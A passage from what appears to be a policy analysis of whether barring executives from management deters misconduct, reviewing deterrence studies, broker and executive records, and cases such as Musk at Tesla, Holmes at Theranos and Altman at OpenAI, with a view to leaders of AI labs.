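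None of these studies compared disqualification with an equally likely fine on the company. The closest evidence comes from wider research on cartel penalties. The CMA's review quotes John Connor and Robert Lande, who surveyed that research in 2012 and concluded that a financial penalty on an individual deters more than a similar one on a company. They added that losing a corporate position is often equivalent to "a very large financial penalty". But they compared penalties of similar size, and a legislature can fine a company thousands of times more than an individual.

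No publicly known survey or experiment has asked AI lab leaders or staff how a personal bar would affect them. Researchers could ask them by adapting Simpson's method. Respondents would read about a chief executive deciding whether to release a model without a promised test, in versions that vary the penalty (a company fine or a five-year bar), the chance of receiving it and the size of a rival's lead. There are too few lab leaders for a large sample, but each could judge several versions, and senior staff could predict what their own chief executive would do. The answers would still be intentions, but they would come from people who understand the pressures.

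### Nursing homes and actual compliance

*Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), by John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai, avoids relying on stated intentions by comparing managers' beliefs with inspection results. In interviews, the heads of 410 Australian nursing homes said how likely they thought detection and punishment were, and how much the penalties would hurt. Government inspectors had separately rated the homes against 31 standards of care.

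Managers who expected harsher penalties did not run more compliant nursing homes. There was slight evidence that compliance depended on how likely managers thought detection was, but this explained little of the difference between good and bad homes.

This is stronger evidence than a survey of intentions, because a manager could not improve the home's rating by giving a flattering answer in an interview. But it does not prove that threats had no effect. Managers whose homes have failed an inspection may expect to be caught again, so the managers of bad homes could be the ones who fear detection most. That would hide a deterrent effect in a comparison made at one point in time. All the homes also faced inspection, so the study cannot show how they would have behaved without it.

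Nursing homes and AI labs can both fail through neglect as well as by choice. A home may fall short because it lacks trained staff, even if its manager never decided to break a rule. The threat of punishment works only on failings that the manager can control. At a lab, the threat of disqualification should affect a decision to skip a test more than the quality of a test that nobody yet knows how to do well.

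### The 2016 review

*What Works?* (2016), a systematic review of corporate crime deterrence by Natalie Schell-Busey, Simpson and two colleagues, drew 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. An effect size puts results from different studies on a common scale so that researchers can average them. The review covered offending by individuals and companies, and compared new laws, punishments, regulators' other activities and combinations of these.

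Single measures had mixed and generally small effects. Combining measures reduced offending more consistently, among both individuals and companies. The reviewers thought regular inspections could have a substantial effect when regulators combined them with cooperation or education.

The review did not estimate the effect of bars separately, and its studies covered such different offenses, industries and methods that their average is a poor guide to any one penalty. When a regulator introduces inspections, advice and penalties together, the result for the combination also doesn't show how much each contributed. A bar might be essential to such a package or add almost nothing to it.

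## What happened to executives, brokers and firms

Researchers can also use employment records and disciplinary databases to follow people after a regulator or an employer has caught them. These studies cover thousands of executives and more than a million American brokers, but nearly all the studies compare wrongdoers with people who behaved well. To measure the effect of a bar, a researcher would have to compare barred wrongdoers with equally guilty people who were not barred. The existing studies are more useful for judging how much a bar could add to other penalties.

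### What executives lose anyway

Most executives accused of false accounting by the authorities lose their jobs. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation*, traced all 2,206 people whom the SEC and the Department of Justice held responsible in 788 enforcement actions between January 1978 and September 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and most of these had been explicitly fired. Twenty-eight percent faced criminal charges and penalties, with prison sentences averaging 4.3 years.

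Earlier researchers had usually checked whether a company changed its top managers after a scandal, which can count innocent people. The founder of Boston Scientific, for example, stepped down as chief executive around the time of an SEC action in which the agency disciplined nobody. Karpoff and colleagues avoided this mistake by following the individuals the authorities had named.

The 93% still overstates what executives lose without a bar. Some of the 2,206 faced restrictions on their future employment, and a company may dismiss an executive because it expects the SEC to demand a bar. The study had no comparison group of innocent executives, some of whom would also have left their jobs in the same years.

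Desai, Hogan and Wilkins (2006) compared companies that restated their earnings in 1997 or 1998 with companies of similar age and size in the same industry. Within 24 months, 60% of the restating companies had lost at least one top manager, compared with 35% of the others. Of the managers who left the restating companies, 85% could not find a comparable job. A restatement can be an honest correction, so some of these managers may have done nothing wrong.

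Founders may be harder to remove. Leone and Liu (2010) studied accounting irregularities at founder-managed companies and reported that 29% of chief executives left, compared with 88% in Karpoff and colleagues' data. The misconduct in the two samples probably also differed in seriousness, so the gap can't be attributed to founder status alone.

Karpoff and colleagues also found that managers were more likely to lose their jobs when the misconduct had cost shareholders more and when the company was better governed. An untested AI model could endanger the public while making money for the lab's investors, which would give the board little financial reason to dismiss the chief executive. Disqualification would then make more difference than it does in an accounting fraud.

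### When misconduct pays

An executive can lose their job over misconduct and still profit from it. Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2018), in *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, estimated what executives gained and lost in serious cases between 2003 and 2015, using 37 cases from SEC fraud actions, 100 shareholder lawsuits that alleged fraud, and 100 restatements that caused sharp falls in the share price. The gains included bonuses and profits on shares, and the losses included fines, forgone pay and the fall in the value of the executive's own shares.

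On average, executives gained $10 million and lost $26.7 million. But 25.9% gained more than they lost, even though their misconduct was discovered. The share was 32.1% in the restatement sample, 24.1% in the lawsuit sample and only 2.7% in the SEC sample, or one of 37 people. The low SEC figure might mean that SEC enforcement makes misconduct unprofitable, but it might also reflect the kind of case the SEC chooses.

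The companies fired 39% of the executives when the misconduct came to light, and 64% of those fired found another job, usually at a small private company. Among the executives who made a net gain, only 7% lost their jobs at that point. The 39% does not prove that companies became more lenient after 2003, because Karpoff and colleagues counted departures up to the end of enforcement and studied only people the authorities pursued. Many executives in the newer study faced no government case.

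Amiram and colleagues then applied Becker's reasoning by asking how many of these executives would have expected to profit if they had known their own gains and losses in advance. The share was 78% with an assumed 5% chance of discovery, more than half with a 25% chance, and 28% with a 95% chance. These estimates leave out disgrace and other losses that can't be measured in money, and they cannot include people who were never caught.

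The study also suggests that lost future earnings may be a small part of an executive's total loss. In one SEC case, the chief financial officer of the computer-storage company OCZ lost about $7.1 million on shares, $404,000 in estimated future earnings and $130,000 in penalties. A bar could have increased only the lost earnings, and any plausible loss of salary would still have been much smaller than the loss on shares. The head of a lab whose shares rose after a premature release would not suffer that loss on shares.

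### Directors and milder cases

Outside directors can lose their seats for poor supervision, but the damage may be limited to that company. Before 2002, many companies secretly backdated executives' stock options to days when the share price was low, so that the executives made a larger profit. *Reputation Penalties for Poor Monitoring of Executive Pay*, by Ertimur, Ferri and Maber, studied outside directors at about 180 companies that announced investigations into the practice.

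Shareholders withheld twice as large a share of their votes from directors of companies involved in the backdating scandal as from directors elsewhere. They were hardest on directors who had served on the committee that set executive pay when the backdating took place. These committee members had about a 17% chance of leaving the board, compared with just under 13% at companies not involved in the scandal. The chance was 29% if the company had to make a large correction to its accounts.

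These directors often sat on other boards too, but Ertimur and colleagues found no penalty there in votes or seats. Earlier research had found that directors lost seats on other boards after restatements and fraud allegations. Companies may have seen backdating as a lesser offense, or accepted that outside directors could not have known about it. A bar would remove a director from every board it covers, whether or not the other companies cared about the scandal.

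Some accused executives even do better than their peers. Ertimur, in *Tainted Executives as Outside Directors*, describes research with Jingjing Zhang and Leah Baer on chief executives, finance chiefs and presidents named in shareholder class actions that ended in settlements. They compared changes in these people's outside board seats from 2002 to 2014 with those of similar executives whom nobody had sued:

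- After severe lawsuits, the odds of losing at least one seat were 1.9 to 2.7 times those of the comparison group.
- After milder lawsuits, the odds of gaining at least one seat were 1.8 to 3.9 times those of the comparison group.

The executives who gained board seats tended to join less prominent companies, companies in their own industry and companies that spent heavily on research. They were less likely than other new directors to join the committees that supervise management. Ertimur concludes that these companies wanted experienced advisers and could not easily find untainted ones. When companies announced the appointment soon after the lawsuit, their share prices fell by about 1% relative to other companies'. After the appointments, the companies' sales growth improved and they became less likely to face shareholder lawsuits.

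This is a concern for AI because frontier labs spend heavily on research and few people have run one. An executive who left a lab over a broken commitment might quickly get offers from other labs. But a settled lawsuit does not establish guilt. Some of the executives in the milder cases may have been innocent, and their new boards could have known that.

### What a bar adds

In serious fraud cases, the executive has usually lost the job already, so a bar mostly prevents a return to management. An SEC officer-and-director bar does this imperfectly because it does not cover small private companies. Most of the dismissed executives whom Amiram and colleagues followed into new jobs went to such companies, which a British disqualification would have stopped them from managing.

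A bar could add more punishment in milder cases, where employers often do nothing, but the SEC and the courts tend to reserve it for worse ones. The British system suits milder cases better because a court can impose a ban of two to five years for less serious conduct. A bar could add most where the company profited from the breach, because employers punish managers who cost them money but have much less reason to punish those who put strangers at risk.

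### Repeat offenders

American brokerage records show how people behave when they stay in an industry after misconduct. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) covers about 1.2 million advisers registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, which includes criminal and regulatory offenses, dismissal over allegations, and disputes that the customer won. About a third of these advisers were repeat offenders according to the journal version (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019), or about a quarter according to the text of the earlier paper.

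Advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The difference remained among advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, so it does not simply reflect some firms having more difficult customers.

About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs within a year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found another job in the industry within a year. They tended to join firms that paid less, employed more people with misconduct records and were less likely to dismiss anyone for new misconduct. Egan and colleagues found much the same pattern when a firm closed and all its advisers had to look for work.

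These figures allow a rough estimate of how much misconduct incapacitation could prevent. If 7% of advisers have a record and they offend at five times the average rate, they commit about 35% of new misconduct. If their replacements behaved like the average adviser, they would commit about 7%, so removing everyone with a record would prevent about 28% of new misconduct. This is probably an upper limit, because an adviser's first offense also puts that adviser in the 7%.

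Such a policy would also remove many people who would never offend again. In the next study, the yearly rate of new misconduct among brokers with records is 2.54%, so a regulator would have to remove about 40 of them to prevent one from offending in a given year. If the rate stayed constant, about 23% would offend at least once in ten years. Barnard's warning about predicting who will reoffend also applies here, even though brokers with records are clearly riskier as a group.

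The data show at most that people with a record still offend more than their colleagues, despite dismissal, fines and the public record itself. They do not measure specific deterrence, because these people may always have been less honest or had riskier jobs, and they might have offended even more without the punishment.

### Moving to another regulator

A bar removes someone only from the work it covers. *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2022) followed 1.2 million people who were registered with FINRA at some point between 2010 and 2020, and matched their names with the registers of investment advisers, futures dealers and state-licensed insurance sellers. Of the 395,887 who left FINRA's oversight, 34% were still working under one of the other regulators.

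Among former brokers who sold insurance, 11.9% had serious misconduct on their records, compared with 4.6% of FINRA brokers. Many insurance sellers offer annuities whose value depends on the stock market, so their work can closely resemble a broker's. Customers have more trouble checking an insurance seller's history than a broker's, because no public national database covers misconduct by insurance sellers.

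The rates of new misconduct after the move were:

| Group | Yearly rate, no earlier record | Yearly rate, earlier record |
|---|---|---|
| Current FINRA brokers | 0.40% | 2.54% |
| Former brokers under any other regulator | 0.24% | 2.65% |
| Former brokers who only sell insurance | 0.22% | 2.83% |
| Former brokers who are only investment advisers | 0.22% | 2.33% |

In the table, former brokers with a record reoffend at a rate of 2.65%, barely higher than the 2.54% for those who stay. The difference is larger for serious misconduct, at 2.59% and 2.00%. Honigsberg and colleagues say the former brokers are much more likely to reoffend, which is a stronger claim than the table supports. The move did not make people with records safer, and the true rate among insurance sellers may be higher than the recorded one because state insurance regulators publish less about misconduct.

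Most of these people had not been barred. They left for many reasons, and more than 90% of those who continued under another regulator already held the second registration. But someone who has been barred can also keep a license from another regulator. FINRA permanently barred Frank Black, the founder of a brokerage firm, in March 2017, after concluding that he had fabricated documents and failed to supervise employees. Black denied this and appealed. Until 2020, his firm's website advertised his long experience without mentioning the bar, and he still had a North Carolina insurance license in January 2022. His lawyer told the researchers that Black sold no insurance and supervised nobody.

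*Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) provides the best evidence on cause and effect. In 2018 and 2019, FINRA proposed rules meant to push risky brokers out of the industry. The proposals caused thousands of high-risk brokers to leave FINRA's oversight, but most stayed in financial services, with 98% registered as insurance sellers. More than 90% of former brokers who moved to insurance kept licenses to sell annuities, and those with a record of misconduct continued to commit it at higher rates.

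Brokers respond to a threat to their position even before it becomes law. In this case they moved to other regulators, which protected customers of FINRA-regulated firms but may have harmed insurance customers. A ban on running frontier AI labs would have a similar weakness if it covered only one country or only the largest developers.

Barred executives can also return to the posts the bar forbids. In 1996, a fraud settlement barred Marlen Johnson from serving as an officer or director of a public company. He later became president of a small public company, R&RX Group, and signed at least four of its reports to the SEC in his own name. The SEC took at least a year to notice and acted only after an outside tip. In late 2002, it asked a court to hold him in contempt.

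At the time, the SEC relied on occasional checks of the names in company reports and expected companies to screen the people they hired. Large companies usually run background checks that would reveal a bar, but small ones often do not. Nobody has counted how many other people returned this way.

### Does the person at the top matter?

Incapacitation works only if the barred person would have behaved worse than their successor. In *Three Essays on Misconduct and Reporting Outcomes*, Kutter (2022) tested whether some chief executives behave worse than others. The first essay uses 28,590 violations by listed American companies between 2000 and 2018, with penalties totaling $57.3 billion. More than 50 federal agencies brought the cases, which included pollution, workplace safety, discrimination and financial violations.

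Kutter estimated a separate effect for each chief executive, after allowing for other influences on the company's record. Chief executives affected whether a company broke the law, how often, and how large the penalties were. They accounted for at least 55.79% of the explained variation in the number of violations.

That percentage is a share of only the variation that the model could explain, and much of the total may remain unexplained. If a model explained 20% of all the differences between companies, for example, chief executives would account for about 11% of the total. Adding a separate effect for every executive also makes a model fit past data better, but some of the improvement may be due to chance.

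The effects were stronger for nonfinancial offenses than for financial ones. Chief executives whose companies committed more safety violations also tended to have more environmental and employment violations, but not more financial ones. This lends some support to barring someone over a broken AI safety commitment, because a leader who disregards one kind of physical or social harm may disregard others. It also suggests that a clean accounting record is a poor predictor of how someone will treat safety.

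Kutter also found that more able chief executives had worse records on nonfinancial offenses. The study measured ability by how much revenue executives produced from the company's resources, or by how investors valued them. Among companies with at least one violation, an executive whose ability was one standard deviation higher had 2.1% more violations and 9.4% larger penalties. The difference in violations is small, but it is consistent with the familiar problem that a board may overlook safety violations by someone who makes the company a great deal of money.

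A board that wants faster growth may hire a leader who takes more risks. The violations would then result partly from the board's strategy, which would remain after the leader was barred. Kutter reduced this problem by excluding appointments that followed a forced departure and still found the link with ability. But boards may also have changed strategy after voluntary departures.

A second essay, written with Katharina Weiß, compares how much chief executives and chief financial officers matter for false accounting. It followed both groups as they moved between companies from 1995 to 2016. After a correction for the extra variables, the share of variation explained rose by 3.6 percentage points when separate effects for chief executives were added, and by 9.4 points when they were added for finance chiefs. The person closest to the accounts thus seemed to matter more than the person in overall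 charge. By analogy, the executive who runs a lab's testing program might influence its quality more than the chief executive does, although the chief executive probably decides whether to release a model without a test.

The pattern is similar at brokerages, where Egan and colleagues found that advisers were more than twice as likely to commit misconduct if their firm's executives and officers had misconduct records themselves. Dishonest leaders may set a bad example or hire people like themselves.

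But some misconduct continues regardless of who holds a post. Of the 1,433 executives in one part of Karpoff and colleagues' data, 28% had joined the company after the false accounting began and were still held responsible for their part in it. Removing one person from such a company might only have made room for another participant. A regulator that wanted to incapacitate a lab's leadership would need to check what the successor did, especially whether they resumed the skipped tests.

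### Before and after accountability rules

The UK's Senior Managers Regime began in 2016. Australia's Banking Executive Accountability Regime followed, applying to the largest banks from July 2018 and to smaller ones a year later. It required banks to register senior executives, record their responsibilities and defer part of their bonuses, and it let the regulator disqualify executives who failed in their duties.

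Evaluations of these regimes have relied mainly on what banks and their managers report. When the Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed the British rules in 2020, most firms said the rules had improved behavior. This is useful evidence about how managers see their jobs, but firms have an incentive to tell their regulator that they have improved. No published study appears to isolate the effect of either regime on actual misconduct.

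Such a study would have to separate the effect of the new rules from the effects of other changes. British banks had recently paid heavy fines for rigging interest rates and misselling insurance, and regulators had introduced tougher rules on bonuses. In Australia, a royal commission (a public inquiry with strong powers to demand evidence) investigated financial industry misconduct throughout 2018. After its final report in February 2019, the chief executive and the chairman of National Australia Bank resigned. A fall in misconduct at the largest banks could be due to the inquiry instead of the new law.

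Australia's smaller banks came under the regime a year after the larger ones, which allows a possible comparison. However, the smaller banks knew the regime was coming, and the inquiry had concentrated on their larger rivals. The number of reported breaches would also be a misleading measure of misconduct. Managers who want evidence that they took reasonable steps may report problems they would once have ignored, so recorded misconduct could rise while actual misconduct fell.

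Even a successful comparison would measure the whole package of written responsibilities, deferred pay, fines and bars, not the effect of bars alone.

The effect of the SEC's bars on false accounting is similarly hard to isolate. Congress made the bars easier to obtain in 2002, and the number that the SEC requested rose from 51 in 2001 to 170 in 2003. But the same law increased prison terms for fraud, required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts and created a new regulator for auditors. Those changes, or the recent collapses of Enron and WorldCom, could also explain any later fall in false accounting.

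No published study appears to isolate the effect of an SEC bar or a British disqualification, either on the person barred or on other executives. The effect of Britain's 2021 extension of disqualification to directors of dissolved companies is hard to isolate because the change coincided with a wave of pandemic loan fraud.

A better study would use cases in which chance affected the penalty. For example, if some judges impose bars more readily than others and courts assign cases at random, similar defendants will receive different penalties. Researchers could then compare the later conduct of defendants assigned to stricter and more lenient judges. This would measure the combined effect of specific deterrence and incapacitation. To separate the two effects, researchers could examine conduct that the bar still allowed, or conduct after it had expired.

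### The verdict on each regime

In the table, "shown" would mean a study had ruled out the main alternative explanations. "Suggested" means indirect evidence or people's own accounts point toward an effect, and "untested" means there is too little evidence to say.

| Regime | General deterrence | Specific deterrence | Incapacitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK disqualification | Suggested | Untested | Untested |
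| SEC officer-and-director bar | Untested | Untested | Suggested |
| FINRA bar | Suggested | Untested | Suggested |
| FINRA expulsion | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| US bank prohibition | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| UK and Australian bank accountability regimes | Suggested | Untested | Untested |
| US health-program exclusion | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| EU cybersecurity suspension | Untested | Untested | Untested |

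The rating for general deterrence by UK disqualification rests on surveys. Companies ranked the penalty highly, but many directors doubted they would be caught. Whether disqualification stops people from running companies is untested, because nobody has measured how many disqualified people do so secretly. Hicks's respondents suggested that many do.

An SEC bar probably keeps most people out of senior posts at large listed companies, where a barred executive would be easy to notice. The Johnson case shows that a bar is less effective at small ones.

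FINRA's rating for general deterrence is based on brokers leaving after it proposed stricter rules in 2018 and 2019. This evidence is indirect because those rules were not bars. FINRA's registration system should keep barred people out of brokerage firms, and because repeat misconduct is common, excluding them could prevent harm. The public benefits less if barred people go on to sell similar products under another regulator.

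The regimes closest to AI safety, which do not require proof of fraud, are among the least studied. No study appears to have examined whether American bank prohibitions have changed how bankers behave, and no EU cybersecurity suspension is publicly known.

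## Cases close to a frontier lab

Most of the brokers and finance chiefs in these studies were replaceable, but investors and staff may see the founder of an AI lab as essential. Four examples are closer to that situation: Elon Musk at Tesla, Elizabeth Holmes at Theranos, a group of founders accused of false claims about their AI, and Sam Altman at OpenAI. They were chosen for their similarity to AI labs, so they illustrate what can happen when someone tries to remove a powerful founder but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

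### Musk at Tesla

On 7 August 2018, Musk, then chairman and chief executive of Tesla, wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking the company private at $420 a share and added "Funding secured." Tesla's shares closed up almost 11% that day. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2018), Musk had met representatives of a sovereign investment fund a week earlier for 30 to 45 minutes, but had never discussed a deal at $420 with them or any other potential funder. Five days before the tweet, he had thought a deal about 50% likely.

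The SEC sued Musk on 27 September, alleging that he had knowingly or recklessly misled investors, and asked for an officer-and-director bar. Tesla's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Is Sued by SEC, Seeking a Ban, Over ‘Funding Secured’ Tweet* (2018). The SEC had offered a milder settlement that would have avoided the lawsuit, but Musk told Tesla's directors that he would resign if they accepted it, and they backed him, according to Laursen's *Tesla Had a Generous Offer to End the SEC Probe* (2018).

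In its lawsuit, the SEC asked the court to bar Musk from leading any public company. Two days after filing it, the SEC (2018) announced a settlement in which he neither admitted nor denied the allegations. He had to give up Tesla's chairmanship for at least three years, but he remained chief executive and kept his shares, about 22% of the company. He and Tesla each paid $20 million, and Tesla had to appoint two independent directors and set up a committee to oversee what he told investors.

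Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, hinted at the reason in Clayton (2018), *Statement Regarding Agreed Settlements with Elon Musk and Tesla*. He wrote that "the skills and support of certain individuals may be important" to a company's future, and that innocent shareholders' interests are often tied to those of the offender. Tesla's share price supported this view. It fell 14% the day after the SEC sued, which cost shareholders about $7 billion, and rose about 17% on the first trading day after the settlement. Some of the recovery probably reflected relief that the lawsuit was over, but investors did not want to lose Musk.

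The threat of a bar therefore worked quickly, but carrying it out would have hurt the investors the SEC exists to protect. A public safety regulator would have less reason to back down for investors' sake.

The SEC may also have doubted that it would win. In February 2023, a jury cleared Musk in a lawsuit by Tesla shareholders over the same tweets. A trial could have left the agency with no bar and no new directors at Tesla.

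In February 2019, the SEC asked a judge to hold Musk in contempt for tweeting about Tesla's production without the approval his settlement required. *Tesla CEO and the SEC Settle Legal Battle* (Hull, 2019) reports that the two sides avoided a ruling by agreeing on a list of topics that needed approval. In November 2021, Musk asked his followers whether he should sell 10% of his Tesla stock, again without approval, according to an Associated Press story in the Journal-News. The SEC opened an investigation, and Musk asked the court to end the agreement.

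In Liman (2022), *Opinion and Order*, the judge refused to release Musk from the restrictions in his SEC settlement. The Second Circuit upheld that decision in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Musk's appeal in 2024. However, the SEC never used his disputed tweets to seek his removal as chief executive. Rosenfeld (2024) describes him as constantly testing the limits of the settlement, and mentions a ban from the companies he founded as one of the harsher responses available to the SEC.

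The agency's next lawsuit against Musk ended in a much milder settlement. In January 2025, it accused him of disclosing his growing stake in Twitter 11 days late in 2022, which allegedly saved him $150 million because other shareholders sold to him for too little. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million Over SEC Twitter Stake Case* (2026) cites Musk's lawyer as saying that the SEC had asked for more than $200 million to settle a month before suing. The agency settled for $1.5 million in May 2026. The SEC's *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003* (2026) explains that a trust pays the penalty and that the agency agreed to drop the case against Musk personally.

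Musk is the trust's sole trustee and beneficiary, and it holds Tesla shares worth more than $180 billion. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan approved the settlement in July despite "significant misgivings" (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s judge has ‘significant misgivings’ about $1.5 million Twitter settlement*). She noted that the SEC had never settled this kind of case with a trust alone, but her power to reject the deal was narrow. She wrote that voters would have to decide whether the government had done enough. In response to criticism, the SEC said that the penalty was the largest ever for such a violation and that the court order effectively binds Musk when he acts through the trust (Stempel, *US judge approves Elon Musk settlement with SEC despite misgivings, 'red flags'*).

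The Twitter lawsuit never threatened Musk's positions as an officer and director, because the SEC can seek an officer-and-director bar only for fraud and it had accused him only of filing late. But the lawsuit shows how much the outcome can depend on who runs the agency. A new administration took office within a week after the SEC sued, and the agency later dropped its demand for the $150 million. The head of an AI lab with powerful political friends might reasonably expect similar treatment.

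Musk lost a title at Tesla but kept control through his job as chief executive, the largest block of shares and a board that sided with him against the regulator. A full bar would affect him more now than in 2018 because SpaceX, which he also leads, has since become a public company.

### Holmes at Theranos

Holmes's settlement with the SEC did more than Musk's to remove a founder from control. According to the SEC's allegations, as summarized in Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), Theranos told investors that its analyzer could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, but it processed most samples on modified commercial machines. It also falsely claimed that the US military used its technology.

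Besides accepting the ten-year bar, Holmes agreed in the March 2018 settlement to return 18.9 million shares and convert her remaining super-voting shares, which carried many votes each, into ordinary ones, according to the SEC's *Elizabeth Holmes, et al. and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani*. These share terms mattered more than the bar because the company was private and she could otherwise have kept choosing its directors indefinitely.

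Even so, Holmes stayed on until prosecutors announced criminal charges against her that June. Theranos dissolved in September. No investors or employees are known to have campaigned for her return, and they had little reason to, since the product did not work. A lab founder who skipped a safety test would be in a stronger position, because the lab's models would still work and might be earning billions.

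Holmes's officer and director bar came from the SEC's civil case, and her prison term came from the separate criminal case. She accepted the bar more than five years before she entered prison in May 2023, and it expires in 2028 even if she is still in prison. Because both penalties followed the same fraud, nobody can tell which made a greater impression on other founders.

Theranos's patients played little part in either outcome. The SEC acted on behalf of investors. In the criminal trial, the jury convicted Holmes on four counts of defrauding investors and acquitted her on the four counts that concerned patients, some of whom had received inaccurate test results. Lawyers can more easily show that a founder lied to a few wealthy investors in person than that she meant to defraud thousands of strangers. They would face the same difficulty with an AI lab whose untested model harmed the public.

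Holmes had earlier faced a bar that depended on safety. In July 2016, the federal agency that certifies medical laboratories revoked the certificate of Theranos's California laboratory after inspectors found failings that put patients in immediate danger. The law bars anyone who owns or operates a laboratory whose certificate is revoked from owning or operating another for two years. The government did not have to show that Holmes had lied or was personally to blame.

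Theranos appealed, and in April 2017 the agency withdrew the revocation. In return, the company agreed to stay out of laboratory testing for two years, though it had already closed that business. Holmes kept her job because the ban on her depended on the revocation. If an AI licensing law included a similar automatic bar, a lab could offer to withdraw a product to protect its founder.

### Founders accused of false claims about AI

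The SEC has sued several founders for overstating what their AI could do, a practice known as "AI washing". In June 2024, the SEC (2024) accused Ilit Raz, founder of the recruitment company Joonko, of defrauding investors of at least $21 million. Joonko said it used AI to find job candidates from underrepresented groups. Raz allegedly lied about the number and quality of Joonko's customers, the number of candidates on its platform and its revenue. The SEC asked for an officer-and-director bar, and prosecutors brought criminal charges the same day. No judgment in either case appears to be public.

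Joonko is a weak precedent for AI because a company in any industry could have lied about its customers and revenue in the same way. *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls Raz's alleged statements basic misrepresentations, and the SEC's enforcement director described the scheme as an "old school" fraud with new buzzwords.

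Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, told investors that its AI completed online purchases without human help and succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. The government alleges that the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors in the Philippines, and later also in Romania, placed the orders by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the automation figures and had staff process investors' orders first so that the app would seem to run smoothly.

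A news report exposed Nate in June 2022, and the company ran out of money and closed in 2023. By then Saniger had sold some of his shares to an investor, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025). The SEC sued him in April 2025 and is seeking a lifetime bar, as Holland & Knight (2025) report. He has pleaded not guilty in a parallel criminal case. The SEC had to serve him in Spain, so the court did not schedule a first conference in the civil case until June 2026, four years after the news report. No verdict is publicly known as of early December.

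Other cases have ended in punishment:

- Paul Roberts, the former chief executive of the advertising-technology company Kubient, pleaded guilty to criminal charges and received a prison sentence of a year and a day. The SEC had accused him of inventing results for software that was supposed to detect fake advertisement views.
- Itai Liptz, who ran the investment firm Rimar, accepted a bar from the investment business over false claims that included its use of AI. He can apply to return after five years, and paid a $250,000 penalty on top of about $214,000 in profits and interest, according to the law firm BCLP. The bar does not stop him from running a technology company.
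- Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, released a video of a prototype that seemed to be driving but was in fact rolling downhill. Nikola agreed to pay $125 million, and a jury convicted Milton of fraud, but President Trump pardoned him in March 2025. Nikola's trucks were not an AI product, but Quinn Emanuel treat the case as a forerunner of the AI ones.

The cases against Raz and Saniger are a poor test of whether the SEC can remove someone from a working company. Joonko and Nate had both closed by the time the agency sued, so the founders had no jobs to lose, and their employees and investors had no company to defend. A bar could only prevent the two founders from leading a public company in the future.

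The cases show why securities law is better suited to false claims about capability than to broken safety promises. Saniger's figure of 93% to 97% described how the app worked at the time, so investigators could check it against the company's records, which they could not do with a promise about future tests.

Nate's investors were paying for automation, so their shares were worthless without it. A lab's investors, by contrast, may lose no money when the lab skips a safety test.

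Investigators could check a false claim that a test was complete, just as they checked Saniger's figure. An executive who hid a model's dangerous abilities would be less like the earlier cases. Raz and Saniger allegedly made their products sound better than they were, but this executive would understate what the model could do. Investors might then pay less for the shares, and would lose money mainly if the danger later led to lawsuits or a recall.

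Another SEC case shows how a danger to the public can enter a securities case indirectly. The agency accused the former head of Stimwave, which made implants to relieve pain, of raising about $41 million with false claims about its device. One part that doctors implanted in patients was allegedly a piece of plastic that did nothing. The SEC could act because the executive had told investors that the device worked and was approved. If the company had funded itself from sales and told investors nothing, the agency would have had no case, regardless of what happened to the patients.

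### Altman's removal and return

OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive on Friday, 17 November 2023, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. On paper, he was easier to remove than most founders because he held no shares in the business and investors had no vote on the directors of the nonprofit that controlled it. Four of the six directors made the decision. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost the chairmanship and resigned as president the same day.

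By Monday, Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, had offered to let Altman and Brockman lead a new AI research group and was willing to hire their colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman, also signed. Many employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

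Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events and concluded that his conduct did not require his removal.

Those involved in Altman's removal disagree about whether safety was a cause. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the directors did not act out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The board gave no such details at the time, which probably made it harder to win over the staff.

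The employees' threat was powerful because the board could reverse its decision and because Microsoft offered them a way to keep working for Altman. No board could reverse a court-ordered bar, but whether employees could still follow Altman would depend on the bar's scope. Under an SEC bar, he could have taken a non-officer research job at Microsoft or started a private lab, and OpenAI's staff could have joined him. A ban on managing any AI company would have removed that option.

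Employees and investors could still put pressure on officials before a court issued an order. Tesla's investors did so in 2018 by selling their shares, without an organized campaign. A government might be even more reluctant than the SEC was to remove a chief executive if most of the lab's researchers threatened to follow that person abroad.

### The attempt to remove Altman in court

In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Musk, the founder of a rival lab, asked a federal court in California to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. He had helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He accused the two men of abandoning its charitable mission for their own profit. He also asked the court to dismantle the for-profit company and return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Ruwitch (2026). The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* gives the figure as $134 billion.

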